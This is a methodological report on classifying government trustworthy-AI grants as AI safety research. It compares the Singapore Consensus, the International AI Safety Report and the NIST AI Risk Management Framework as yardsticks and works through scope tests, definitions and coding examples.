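# Using the Singapore Consensus, the International AI Safety Report and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework to decide which trustworthy-AI grants are safety research

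## The classification problem and the three documents

"Trustworthy AI" is a label that funders and standards bodies use for artificial intelligence with a set of desired properties, typically reliability, security, explainability, privacy and fairness. The label has appeared in public research policy since at least 2019, when the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, issued a Recommendation on AI. The OECD wrote that governments should consider long-term public investment in research "to spur innovation in trustworthy AI", as quoted in *A new approach to measuring government investment in AI-related R&D* on the OECD's AI site. The label there describes the kind of AI that governments want, not a field of research.

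AI safety research, broadly the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, overlaps only partly with trustworthy-AI research, which makes it hard to total public spending on AI safety research. Suppose a funder has awarded $50 million under a trustworthy-AI programme. Counting all of it as safety research would probably include a good deal of ordinary applied machine learning, while counting none would leave out work on robustness and interpretability that many safety researchers consider part of their field. An analyst who counts only some of the money needs a rule for deciding which grants qualify, and has to be able to defend that rule to people who would have preferred a different total.

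### Grant records and coding

A public grant record usually gives only a title, an abstract of a few paragraphs, the programme name and the amount. It rarely includes a breakdown of funding by strand of the project. Coding means assigning each grant to one or more categories by a written rule, so that a second person could code the same records and see where they disagree with the first.

The OECD has done this at scale for a simpler question, whether a project involves AI at all. Its paper *Measuring the AI content of government-funded R&D projects* covers 13 funding databases from eight countries and the EU. According to *A new approach to measuring government investment in AI-related R&D*, a project counts as AI-related if its abstract contains one unambiguous term, such as "machine learning" or "computer vision", or at least two ambiguous ones, such as "neural network", which might refer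 to a brain. The team started from two existing lists of AI terms, used a word-embedding model to find words used in similar ways in AI journals and in the funding databases, and pruned the result by hand. By this rule, AI-related projects received $207 million from the 13 funding streams in 2001 and almost $3.6 billion in 2019, though gaps in the early data exaggerate the growth.

The same team then sorted the AI projects into 21 topics under five themes: general techniques, fields such as computer vision, medical applications, other applications, and prerequisites and impact (including education and social effects). Safety is not one of the themes, and it would not be easy to add by the same method. An abstract that mentions "machine learning" is decent evidence that the project involves it, but the word "trustworthy" is weak evidence of what a project studies, because applicants to a trustworthy-AI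 programme have every reason to use it.

An alternative is to borrow the categories from a document that experts have already agreed on. This report calls such a document a yardstick. *Measuring governments' R&D funding response to COVID‑19*, an OECD paper, is a good precedent. It allocated project funding to the research priorities in the World Health Organization's COVID-19 R&D Blueprint. A yardstick for AI safety has to supply four things. To see why, suppose a university receives $900,000 for "Trustworthy machine learning for chest X-rays". One strand makes the classifier work reliably on images from unfamiliar scanners, a second explains its outputs to radiologists, and a third checks whether its error rates differ between groups of patients.

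The analyst first needs a scope test to determine whether the grant studies the right kind of AI system and does the right kind of research. An X-ray classifier is a narrow system, built for one task, so a test that admits only general-purpose AI (AI that can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide range of tasks, such as a large language model) would exclude the grant. If the grant passes, the analyst needs categories for the three strands, with definitions precise enough to determine whether "holding up on unfamiliar scanners" belongs in a given category.

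The fourth requirement is a rule for mixed cases, and it can change the total more than the other three. If only the first strand qualifies, the award contributes $900,000 under a rule that counts the whole grant when any strand qualifies, $300,000 under a rule that splits the money equally among strands, and nothing under a rule that goes by the project's main purpose, if the analyst takes that to be radiology.

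### Who wrote the documents, and why

The Singapore Consensus, the International AI Safety Report and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework are the obvious documents to use in deciding which trustworthy-AI grants are safety research. All three came out of long consultations with large numbers of experts, but none was written to classify grants.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) is a list of research problems. It came out of a conference in Singapore on 26 April 2025 that drew more than 100 participants from 11 countries. An eight-member planning committee wrote a consultation draft based partly on earlier lists of research priorities from companies, governments and academics. The committee circulated the draft to everyone attending and revised it over several rounds of written and spoken comments. Contributors included staff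 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, from government AI safety institutes, and from universities in China, the United States and elsewhere, all in their individual capacities. The document divides technical safety research into risk assessment, development (building trustworthy systems) and control (monitoring systems after deployment and intervening where needed).

*Strengthening global AI Safety*, written by officials of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes the Consensus as a living document whose purpose is to provide "a practical, shared research agenda". A second meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026 brought together more than 100 participants from 13 countries, and Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the updated Consensus that July. They moved societal resilience, which is society's capacity to withstand failures and misuse of AI, out of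 the control area and into a fourth area of its own. IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026* attributes the update to a year of more capable models, more AI agents and more misuse.

The *International AI Safety Report* reviews evidence for policymakers. Governments agreed to support it at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Ninety-six experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the OECD, the EU and the United Nations (Bengio, 2025). It covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks come with it, and what techniques exist to reduce those risks.

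Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) followed in February with a second edition, guided by over 100 experts. Outside specialists reviewed early drafts. The advisory panel, senior researchers, and reviewers from industry and civil society then commented on a consolidated draft, and the writers made the final decisions. This edition is narrower than the first because it focuses on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of general-purpose AI capabilities.

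The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, published the oldest of the three documents, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, in January 2023. Congress had called for it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and NIST developed it through a formal request for information, three workshops, and public comment on a concept paper and two drafts. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page, more than 240 organisations took part over 18 months. The framework is voluntary and is meant for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI in any sector, including hospitals buying diagnostic tools as well as companies training language models. It gives seven characteristics of a trustworthy system and sets out what an organisation should do to manage risk under four headings: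 govern, map, measure and manage.

The three documents are less independent than they appear. Bengio chairs the Report and sat on the committees behind both editions of the Consensus. Sören Mindermann was scientific lead of the first Report and a lead writer of the 2026 Consensus. Stephen Casper, who along with Mindermann drafted the Consensus most often, was in the writing group for both Reports. Song and colleagues present the Consensus as building on the Report and list NIST among their other sources. If a grant qualifies as safety research under both the Consensus and the Report, that is closer to one opinion than to two. Agreement between either of them and the NIST framework is stronger evidence, because NIST finished its text before the other two existed and wrote it for a different audience.

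### Properties, risks and research

The difference that matters most for coding is in what each document sorts.

| Document | What it sorts | Some of its headings | What the coder has to ask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIST framework | Properties of AI systems | Valid and reliable; safe; privacy-enhanced | Does the project aim to give systems this property, or to measure it? |
| International AI Safety Report | Risks, and safeguards against them | Cyberattacks; loss of control; technical safeguards and monitoring | Does the project study this risk, or work on this safeguard? |
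| Singapore Consensus | Research | Loss-of-control risk assessment; verification; AI system monitoring | Does the project do this research? |

A grant pays for a research activity. Of the three documents, only the Consensus has categories of research activities, so a coder can compare a grant's abstract directly with the Consensus headings. To use either of the other two, the analyst has to write a sentence connecting the research to the property or the risk, because neither document contains one.

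NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI describe a system in use and the people and organisations around it, not a grant. The natural way to apply them to grants is to count a grant towards a characteristic if it helps systems to have it. But nearly every engineering project hopes to produce something reliable. Under a loose reading, a grant to build a flood-forecasting model is reliability research because the team wants the forecasts to be reliable. A stricter reading would require the project to produce knowledge about reliability that someone could use on other systems. Both readings are fair, and they could give very different totals. The framework doesn't help to choose between them, because NIST deferred "priority research" to a separate roadmap.

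The Report raises a different difficulty because it lists both risks and safeguards, and a grant can fit the first list without fitting the second. For example, a grant might study what happens to junior office jobs when firms adopt chatbots. Both editions of the Report list labour market impacts as a risk. The grant is therefore AI safety research if studying a listed risk is enough, but almost certainly isn't if the project has to develop or test a safeguard. The Consensus classifies research by what the researchers do. It places methods for measuring AI's effects on society, including labour, under risk assessment, so the coder checks whether the grant's abstract describes a method of measurement.

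The OECD's own work includes both situations. The WHO blueprint listed research priorities, as the Singapore Consensus does. The UN's Sustainable Development Goals are aims for the world, such as "zero hunger", so a grant can't be an instance of one. *Assessing the relevance of R&D funding towards societal goals* (Aristodemou, Appelt and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a model to judge how relevant a project description is to each goal, and allows for funding that serves several goals at once. An analyst coding grants by NIST's characteristics also needs a way to judge how project descriptions relate to them, even if it is only a paragraph in a codebook.

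The Consensus's categories fit well, but they are a list of priorities, so a topic missing from the list is not necessarily outside safety research. The contributors may have thought it was not safety research, considered it less urgent, or never raised it. Only the first of these is a reason to leave a grant out of the total. The scope statement is better evidence for exclusion than a missing heading, because there the Consensus states explicitly what it leaves out.

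Overlap among the headings, by contrast, causes little trouble. Song and colleagues give the example of an external filter that blocks questions about bioweapons, which falls under a different area depending on whether one treats the filter as part of the system. A coder deciding only whether the grant is safety research doesn't need to choose between the areas, since every area counts as safety research.

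### What authority each document claims

The Singapore Consensus deliberately avoids ruling on what counts as safety research. Song and colleagues explain that their glossary only records how they use the terms, with no claim that their definitions are better than anyone else's. They had found that researchers use many definitions that are not equivalent, and they chose to be inclusive. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues report a high level of agreement on what the priorities are, but add that "not all contributors agree" on how to rank them. This supports using the Consensus to decide whether a grant counts as safety research, but not to weight grants, for instance by counting a dollar spent on control as worth more than a dollar spent on benchmarks.

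In its treatment of funding, the 2026 Consensus is closer to the analyst's purpose than the other two documents. Bengio and colleagues call it "not a policy document", but they hope it will inform research funding, and partly for that reason they include a note that regroups the priorities by policy area. They have future funding in mind, so using the list to classify past awards modestly extends that purpose.

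The Report claims less and recommends no specific policies in either edition. In the first, Bengio says that the contributing experts "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major" about capabilities, risks and mitigations. Song and colleagues described the Report as having the backing of 33 governments, but each edition carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the governments that supported it. Bengio and colleagues explain that they narrowed the focus of the 2026 edition partly to complement other assessments, including the work of a UN scientific panel, so a risk dropped between editions may only have been left for another assessment to cover.

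The NIST framework's authority comes from a statutory mandate and wide participation, but the mandate was to help organisations manage risk, and the framework does not define what counts as safety research. NIST also does not set the relative importance of the seven characteristics, because that depends on where an organisation uses the system.

NIST is also revising its framework. According to a notice above the online version of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the agency to revise the framework and remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. A total coded with version 1.0 may not match one coded with its successor, so an analyst should cite the version of the framework and the editions of the Consensus and the Report.

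## Which AI systems and which research each document admits

A scope test can be based on which AI system a grant concerns, what kind of research it pays for, and what kind of risk it addresses. The NIST framework sets almost no limit on any of the three. The Singapore Consensus limits the AI systems and the kinds of research, while the 2026 International AI Safety Report limits the AI systems and the kinds of risk.

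### General-purpose and narrow systems

NIST defines an AI system as an engineered or machine-based system that produces outputs such as "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for a given set of objectives, and it describes its framework as "use-case agnostic". The chest X-ray classifier from the earlier example meets this definition, and so would a spam filter. If an analyst has already selected the AI projects with something like the OECD's keyword method, NIST's definition will exclude almost none of them.

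The Singapore Consensus and the International AI Safety Report cover general-purpose AI, and both editions of the Consensus take their definition from the Report. In the 2025 Report, Bengio still counts a model as general-purpose after someone has adapted it mainly to a narrower set of tasks, and also counts any system based on that model. In the 2026 Report, Bengio and colleagues give ranking search results, classifying animal species and playing chess as examples of narrow AI.

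This definition depends on the underlying model, not the application. Suppose one team trains an X-ray classifier from scratch, while another fine-tunes a general vision-language model (trains it further on a smaller, specialised dataset) to do the same job. Only the second team's grant passes the test, even if their research questions are identical. The distinction isn't entirely arbitrary, since the fine-tuned classifier may inherit odd behaviour from a model that the hospital knows little about. But as more applied teams build on general-purpose models, more of their grants will pass, even if the amount of safety research stays the same. An analyst comparing 2019 with 2026 can expect some of the growth to come from this shift.

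A model can also be general-purpose within a single field. Both editions of the Report include AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules. The 2026 edition explains that researchers can adapt models trained to predict protein structure for other tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact or designing cyclic peptides. It also lists robotics and navigation systems.

The Report also limits which AI systems it covers, and it would be a mistake to apply that limit to grants. The 2025 edition concentrates on general-purpose AI at least as capable as the most advanced systems of the time, and the 2026 edition on "the most capable general-purpose AI systems". Bengio and colleagues note that developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so university teams mostly can't do it and often experiment on smaller models. Applying the limit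 literally would exclude much of that work. It makes more sense to read the limit as defining which systems' risks the Report assesses than as defining which experiments are relevant to those risks.

### A narrow system with a method that might carry over

The 2025 *Singapore Consensus* focuses "primarily" on general-purpose AI, which seems to leave some room for other systems. The 2026 edition keeps "primarily" but adds that "narrow systems such as self-driving cars are therefore out of scope".

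A hypothetical $600,000 grant would fund a team to prove mathematically that a self-driving car's vision network will not misread a road sign when someone alters a few pixels. The team would test its method only on road signs. The grant passes NIST's test but fails the 2026 Consensus's test, which excludes self-driving cars by name. However, both editions of the Consensus list formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification) as a research area, and the proof technique might work on the neural networks inside language models.

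There is a decent case for counting this grant as safety research, because it funds a method that could remain useful after the first system it is tried on is retired. Bengio used evidence about narrow systems throughout the 2025 Report and called narrow AI potentially "highly relevant from a risk and safety perspective", citing harms such as car crashes and biased hiring decisions. He left narrow AI outside the Report's scope because general-purpose AI was advancing fastest, its risks were less well understood, and other forums already covered narrow systems. None of these reasons implies that research on narrow systems isn't safety research. The definition of the AI "frontier" in the governments' Bletchley Park declaration, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, also includes "relevant specific narrow AI" alongside highly capable general-purpose models.

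But almost any machine-learning method might carry over to larger models. If that possibility is enough, the scope test excludes very little, and applicants have every incentive to mention it. The Consensus also recommends borrowing risk-analysis techniques from nuclear safety and aircraft flight control, but nobody would count the original aviation research as AI safety research. And the road-sign project may avoid much of what makes general-purpose systems difficult. A road sign has one correct reading, so it is fairly easy to specify what the network should do. For general-purpose systems, Song and colleagues treat specification as a research problem in its own right, partly because people disagree about how such systems should behave, and a better proof technique would not settle that disagreement.

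The case against counting narrow-system grants in the main total seems stronger. A workable rule is to count one only if the team plans to test or adapt its method on a general-purpose model. The analyst can record the other candidates as "narrow, possible transfer" and publish their sum separately, so that a reader who disagrees can add it. Someone using the 2025 edition could reasonably include them from the start, citing its word "primarily", but would have to state this choice.

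Some projects build a narrow system to protect people from a general-purpose one. For example, both editions of the Consensus recommend work on classifiers that detect AI-generated images and text. Such a classifier does one task, so it is narrow by the Report's definition, as is a filter that blocks a chatbot's unsafe responses. It is better for a coder to ask which system creates the risk than whether the system in the grant is general-purpose, because the second question would exclude research that the Consensus explicitly recommends.

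| What the grant concerns | NIST framework | 2026 Consensus and Report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X-ray classifier trained only on X-rays | Admitted | Not admitted |
| X-ray classifier fine-tuned from a general vision-language model | Admitted | Admitted |
| Self-driving car with a purpose-built vision network | Admitted | Not admitted |
| Self-driving car running on a general robotics model | Admitted | Unclear |
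| Detector for AI-generated video | Admitted | Admitted, because of the systems that generate the video |

The fourth row is unclear because the 2026 Consensus excludes self-driving cars as an example of narrow systems, but the definition it borrows would admit any system based on a general-purpose model. The Consensus excludes the cars for being narrow, so the definition should probably take precedence.

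### Technical work and policy research

Both editions of the Consensus cover "technical AI safety research" and exclude AI policy research. They also restrict themselves to work that makes AI more trustworthy "rather than merely more powerful". Because of the word "merely", a project that improves both trustworthiness and performance can still pass. Bengio and colleagues warn against "safetywashing", the use of safety to justify work with no net safety benefit. In their example, techniques for overseeing highly capable systems, which are close to the centre of the field, could also help developers build systems that humans can't reliably monitor. An abstract is unlikely to show whether a project has net value for safety, so a coder can only check whether trustworthiness is a stated aim.

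Neither edition's glossary defines "technical" or "policy research", so the contents are the best guide to what the words mean.

They are broader than the scope statement suggests. Under field tests, Song and colleagues include studies of AI's current effects on labour, inequality, market concentration and education. The 2026 edition keeps this list and adds examples, including a UNICEF finding that 1.2 million children in 11 countries had disclosed that someone had turned their images into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year, and an analysis of a ChatGPT discussion forum where talk of emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported on it. A team could do this kind of social science without training a model.

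Organisational safety is a similar case. The 2025 edition includes the study of processes and incentives inside AI companies, such as whether staff who discover worrying behaviour in a model can raise it with senior leadership. Bengio and colleagues go further in 2026, judging that existing methods could probably have prevented some recent incidents and calling for research into the internal processes that lead companies to apply too few safeguards. A management scholar could do this research by interviewing staff.

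So "technical" can't mean computer science. It more plausibly means that the research should produce a method, a measurement or a tool, and not advice on what governments should require. Under this reading, a study measuring how chatbots affect the wages of junior office workers would pass, but a study of whether governments should tax firms that automate those jobs would not. This reading also explains how the 2026 Consensus handles AI systems that companies use internally before any public release. The Consensus calls such use a "technical governance problem" and proposes research on secure infrastructure through which outside authorities could learn about it. A grant to build that infrastructure passes, while a grant to compare how national laws treat internal use would presumably fail, although it addresses the same problem.

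The Consensus excludes policy work, but not because it considers that work irrelevant to safety. Song and colleagues stress that technical solutions for general-purpose AI are "necessary" but "not sufficient" for the overall safety of AI. A total based on the Consensus therefore covers only technical research on general-purpose AI, and the analyst should label it that way.

The other two documents have no equivalent boundary. NIST describes AI systems as "inherently socio-technical", meaning that risks depend partly on who operates a system and in what social setting. The Report draws on both socioeconomic and technical evidence and reviews institutional practices along with technical safeguards. A coder using either document has no grounds to reject a grant just because the researchers are economists or lawyers.

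### Societal resilience as a fourth area

In 2025, societal resilience was covered in a single paragraph at the end of the chapter on control. Song and colleagues called for research on how to protect economic, biological and information-security infrastructure against AI-enabled disruption, how institutions and norms might adapt to AI systems that act autonomously, and how to coordinate after incidents. In 2026, the topic got its own chapter. Bengio and colleagues explain that growing numbers of misuse and malfunction incidents had shown that prevention efforts were insufficient.

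The first part of the new chapter covers monitoring of the wider AI ecosystem, including watermarking AI-generated content and tracing where a model came from. The 2025 edition already included these topics in its section on control, so the reorganisation doesn't change whether a grant on watermarking counts as safety research.

The rest of the chapter is harder to fit within the limit to technical research. One of its goals is to improve AI literacy, including the public's ability to avoid manipulation by AI-generated propaganda and scams. A grant to teach this in schools produces lessons but no method or measurement. Since the Consensus is a list of research priorities, it makes sense to count a trial of which lessons work, but not the teaching itself.

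A section on institutions for AI agents is harder to fit. It proposes reputation and contracting mechanisms for agents, changes to market mechanisms so that agents can take part, and "Model Specification Institutions", which would give guidance on what AI behaviour is acceptable. A reputation system is plausibly a technical product, because somebody has to design the scoring and make it hard to cheat. Designing an institution to give guidance on acceptable behaviour is much harder to distinguish from policy research. The chapter's summary of priorities also includes "studying which levers governments and companies can use to mitigate risks", which is policy research in the ordinary sense.

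The technical limit therefore holds only partly in the 2026 edition. An analyst could enforce the scope statement strictly and reject these projects, or follow the contents and admit them. Admitting them seems better, because the contributors discussed and revised the specific priorities, and it would be strange to use their document to exclude a project that does exactly what one of those priorities describes. The policy exclusion would still apply to everything the contents don't name, such as comparative studies of AI legislation or research on treaty negotiations. The choice of edition thus changes the result. The 2026 Consensus explicitly includes AI literacy, whereas an analyst using the 2025 edition would have to read the paragraph on resilience broadly to admit a project on it.

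Resilience research also makes it harder to decide which AI systems qualify. In a note that regroups the research by policy area, Bengio and colleagues recommend screening commercial orders for synthetic DNA, to make it harder for someone to build a biological weapon with AI assistance. A screening project may involve no general-purpose AI. If analysts count every project that would make society more resilient to such an attack, they could include large parts of the biosecurity budget in the AI safety total. A sensible restriction is to count resilience work only where the abstract ties it to harms that AI causes or makes easier.

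### Emerging risks

Of the three documents, only the 2026 Report restricts itself to "emerging risks", those at the frontier of general-purpose AI capabilities. It gives several reasons for this. The Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the 2023 summit, held that "particular safety risks" arise at the frontier, including misuse, loss of control and cybersecurity risks. The Declaration also recognised broader concerns such as human rights and fairness, which the Report leaves to other assessments, including the UN panel's. The Report also argues that a careful review is most valuable where scientific understanding is thinnest. Policymakers there face what it calls the "evidence dilemma", because acting early may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

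These are good reasons to divide work between international assessments but weaker reasons for a funding analyst to exclude a grant, because leaving a topic to the UN panel doesn't make research on it any less relevant to safety.

The 2025 edition had sections on 13 risks and the 2026 edition has eight, having dropped bias and privacy among others. The eight are:

- AI-generated content and criminal activity
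- influence and manipulation
- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical risks
- reliability challenges
- loss of control
- labour market impacts
- risks to human autonomy

A coder should work from this list rather than from the definition. Some of the listed risks have already materialised, although the definition calls them "emerging", and Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence on harms from AI-generated media as robust. A coder couldn't derive the list from the phrase "at the frontier of capabilities" either, because the most advanced models can produce both biased and false outputs, yet the list includes reliability but not bias. NIST, by contrast, recognises AI risks that are "long- or short-term, high- or low-probability, systemic or localized", so a grant can't fail its test for addressing the wrong sort of risk.

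Even with the list, many abstracts will be hard to place because they name no risk. Suppose a team proposes to "identify and edit the internal features that determine how language models answer questions". The technique might remove a model's knowledge of dangerous pathogens, which would address a listed risk, or a stereotype about nurses, which would address a risk that the 2026 edition dropped. The team may not have decided which to try first.

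When an abstract names no risk, the least bad option is to go by the Report's safeguards, because a coder can usually tell from an abstract whether a project develops a technique for making models safer or for monitoring them. The restriction to emerging risks then doesn't help decide which of these grants count, since the same safeguard can address risks on and off the list. Inferring the most likely risk would let nearly everything through, because a determined coder can connect almost any work on language models to reliability, which in the Report includes fabricated information and flawed code. Requiring the abstract to name a listed risk would be easier to apply consistently, but it would penalise basic research and reward applicants who add a sentence about bioweapons.

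### The scope test in order

A coder can combine all this into four steps, skipping those that don't apply to the chosen yardstick.

1. **All three documents.** Does the project study AI systems, or harm that AI systems cause or make easier? If not, exclude it. For the NIST framework, the scope test ends here.
2. **Consensus and Report.** Is the system that gives rise to the risk general-purpose, or based on a general-purpose model? If not, exclude the grant unless the team will test or adapt its method on a general-purpose model.
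3. **Consensus only.** Does the project aim to make AI more trustworthy or society more resilient to it, by producing a method, measurement or tool? If not, does it do other research that the chosen edition specifically names? Exclude it if both answers are no.
4. **Report only.** Does the project study a risk listed in the chosen edition, or work on a safeguard that the edition reviews? If neither, exclude it.

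Abstracts should nearly always contain enough information for the first step. The second step is likely to be the hardest, especially for applied projects. If an abstract describes "a deep learning model for detecting pneumonia", a reader can't tell whether the team will train a new network or fine-tune a general-purpose one, and the applicants may not know yet. The project's later publications would often settle the matter, but looking them up for thousands of grants would take a long time. The start date is weaker evidence, since few applied teams had general-purpose models to build on before about 2020.

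The third step is easier because applicants have to describe what they will do, though many will promise better performance and better trustworthiness in the same sentence. The information missing at the fourth step is usually the risk, so the coder has to rely on the safeguard instead.

When information is missing, a coder should record "unclear" instead of guessing. If $30 million of grants clearly pass and another $12 million are unclear, the analyst can report a range of $30 million to $42 million. A wide range would justify the extra work of reading publications. The amounts that pass and fail in a real set of awards depend on the categories as well as the scope test.

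## What "safe" means in each document

A grant that passes the scope test must also be about safety, and often the analyst's only evidence is that the funder called it "trustworthy AI". Whether that label is enough depends on how each document relates safety to trustworthiness. NIST treats safety as one part of trustworthiness. The 2025 Singapore Consensus uses "safe" and "trustworthy" almost interchangeably. The International AI Safety Report classifies risks rather than properties, so a project's aim of making AI trustworthy doesn't settle whether it counts as safety research.

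### One characteristic among seven

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the risk management framework, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI systems:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient, meaning able to resist attacks and to recover from unexpected events
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, which includes keeping harmful bias in check

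NIST took its definition of "safe" from ISO/IEC TS 5723, a vocabulary of trustworthiness published in 2022 by two international standards bodies. By this definition, AI systems should not, under defined conditions, create "a state in which human life, health, property, or the environment is endangered".

The definition sets no minimum for how advanced the system is or how many people it could hurt. A warehouse robot that might break a worker's foot is unsafe, and so is a chatbot that might help someone make a nerve agent, though NIST says that risks of serious injury or death call for the most urgent attention. But a system is unsafe in this sense only if it could harm life, health, property or the environment. A hiring model that marks down applicants for their accents is unjust but endangers none of these, and NIST deals with it under fairness.

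The phrase "under defined conditions" narrows the definition further, because somebody has to define the conditions. This is manageable for an X-ray classifier (adult patients, specified scanner models) but much harder for a chatbot that people use for almost anything. NIST covers unanticipated uses mainly under robustness, which it groups with validity and reliability. It says a robust system should minimise potential harm to people even in an unexpected setting, which many researchers would call safety.

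NIST's diagram of the seven characteristics puts "valid and reliable" at the base because NIST considers it a necessary condition of trustworthiness. A valid system has been shown to meet the requirements of its intended use, and a reliable one performs as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. A hospital shouldn't trust a classifier that misses half of all pneumonia cases, even if it protects patients' privacy perfectly and explains every output.

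NIST draws "accountable and transparent" as a vertical box beside the other characteristics because it relates to all of them. People need information about a system to check whether it is secure or fair, and to seek redress when it harms them. Transparency doesn't guarantee any of the other characteristics, but NIST notes that it is hard to tell whether an opaque system has them. This characteristic also covers the organisation around the system, including who made which design and deployment decisions.

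Reliability research isn't necessarily safety research, even though the diagram shows everything else resting on reliability. Similarly, a grant to improve power stations isn't medical research, even though an intensive care unit can't run without electricity.

### Narrow and broad readings of NIST

An analyst using the NIST framework can count as safety research only work on the characteristic "safe" (the narrow reading) or work on any of the framework's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI (the broad reading). The $900,000 chest X-ray grant from the earlier example has one strand on reliability, one on explanations and one on error rates across groups of patients. The whole grant is safety research under the broad reading, but none of it is under the narrow reading if the analyst classifies each strand by the framework's headings.

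A misread X-ray can endanger a patient's health, so all three strands arguably make the system safer by NIST's own definition. But if that were enough to count as safety research, the narrow reading would become the broad one for nearly every system used in a hospital or a vehicle. The narrow reading therefore has to require that a project work on preventing the danger itself, not just on a property that happens to make danger less likely. NIST's examples of practical approaches to safety include rigorous simulation, real-time monitoring, and the ability to shut a system down or have a human step in, so a fourth strand that passed doubtful images to a radiologist would count.

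NIST's text doesn't support the broad reading, in which all seven characteristics are kinds of safety. "Safe" is one item on the list, with its own definition and recommended methods, and there would be no reason to list it separately if the other six were also kinds of safety. NIST also compares privacy with safety and security when it explains how technical features can promote or reduce privacy, which would be odd if privacy were a kind of safety. The trade-offs NIST describes, such as the one between interpretability and privacy, are weaker evidence because two kinds of safety could also conflict.

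The best evidence for the broad reading is the NIST framework's remark that approaches which enhance trustworthiness can reduce negative AI risks. But the remark supports something close to that reading only if safety research means research that reduces risks from AI. NIST doesn't supply that definition, since its word for the whole set of characteristics is "trustworthiness".

### A near-synonym in the Singapore Consensus

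The introduction to the 2025 Singapore Consensus refers to a debate about how to ensure that AI is "safe, i.e., trustworthy, reliable, and secure". NIST treats reliability and security as parts of trustworthiness, so under this wording "safe" and "trustworthy" mean nearly the same thing.

One parenthetical phrase is weak evidence, especially as the glossary defines neither word, but the rest of the Singapore Consensus is consistent with it. The scope statement describes safety research as work on making AI more trustworthy, and the chapter on development is titled "Developing Trustworthy, Secure and Reliable Systems". Few passages, if any, seem to depend on a difference between the two words.

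The Consensus relies on the idea of a specification, a definition of how the system should behave, and has no equivalent of NIST's seven characteristics. Researchers specify the behaviour, build a system to match, and verify that it does. They then validate the specification and the finished system by checking whether they meet the needs of "the user, developer, or society". A trustworthy system in this sense does what people have good reason to want from it, which could include treating groups equally or keeping information confidential. Because this definition doesn't show which of NIST's characteristics the Consensus covers, a coder has to look for each one among the research headings.

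### Managing risks in the International AI Safety Report

The 2025 Report groups its 13 risks into malicious use (such as cyberattacks), malfunctions (such as loss of control) and systemic risks (such as damage to labour markets). The 2026 edition keeps the three groups but lists fewer risks. On this approach, safety research is any research that helps people understand or reduce the listed risks. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) similarly says that the Report frames safety as an effort to manage "the full spectrum of risks from advanced AI".

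The Report also defines safety more narrowly, as a property of a system. In the 2026 glossary, Bengio and colleagues describe a safe AI system as one that is unlikely to cause harm through "malicious misuse or system malfunctions". The definition omits systemic risks, which makes sense for a property of a single system, because the glossary attributes these risks to how AI changes behaviour, organisations and society, not directly to what AI can do. A customer-service agent that never made a mistake and that nobody could misuse would be safe by this definition, even if it put thousands of call-centre staff out of work.

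A coder who relied on the glossary would therefore reject research on labour market impacts and human autonomy, two of the eight risks in the 2026 edition. It seems better to follow the list of risks, because the glossary describes safe systems and the coder is classifying research.

"Trustworthy" is a much less important term in the Report than in the other two documents. The 2025 edition has three sections on reducing risk: "Training more trustworthy models", one on monitoring, and one on technical methods for privacy. It treats making models trustworthy as part of safety work, while NIST treats safety as one characteristic of trustworthy AI.

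Two papers draw different lessons from the Report's 2025 edition. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (2025) defines AI safety as ensuring that systems function as intended while preventing harm, adds that this ensures "reliability and trustworthiness", and presents the definition as consistent with the Report's implicit one. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the Report from the discipline of system safety, objects to treating safety as model reliability. It argues that engineers can design safety only into whole systems, including the people and organisations that use them. If that is right, a grant to make a language model more reliable isn't safety research until somebody studies the setting in which people will use it. The Report doesn't go that far, since it lists reliability challenges as a risk in their own right.

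### From "trustworthy" to "safety research"

The inference "this is a trustworthy-AI grant, so it is safety research" comes out differently under each yardstick.

| Yardstick | Does the inference hold? | What the analyst still has to show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NIST, narrow reading | No | The project works on preventing danger to life, health, property or the environment |
| NIST, broad reading | Yes, by relabelling | Only that the project studies one of the seven characteristics |
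| Singapore Consensus | Yes, after the scope test | The project does the right kind of research on general-purpose AI |
| International AI Safety Report | Not by itself | The project addresses a listed risk or works on a safeguard that the edition reviews |

Suppose a trustworthy-AI grant funds work to make a bank's loan-scoring model treat applicants from different districts alike. The grant fails the narrow NIST reading because an unfair refusal doesn't endanger anything on NIST's list. If the bank trained the model only on loan records, the grant also fails the Consensus and both editions of the Report, because the model isn't general-purpose. If the bank adapted a general-purpose language model, the grant passes the scope test and the Consensus gloss favours counting it. The 2025 Report would also count it because that edition lists bias, but the 2026 edition doesn't list bias.

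Under the broad NIST reading, the grant counts in every case, but only because the analyst has defined "safety research" as "trustworthiness research". It is reasonable to add up spending on all seven characteristics, but the accurate name for the total is "spending on trustworthy AI". Calling it "spending on AI safety" would mislead most readers about what the money funded.

The inference under the Consensus is also weaker than it looks, because it assumes that the funder uses "trustworthy" in the same sense as the Consensus. A funder that used NIST's seven characteristics in its call for proposals may have attracted projects that match no research heading in the Consensus. The gloss is a reason to expect most general-purpose grants in such a programme to qualify, but the analyst still needs to check each one.

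### The case for an inclusive definition

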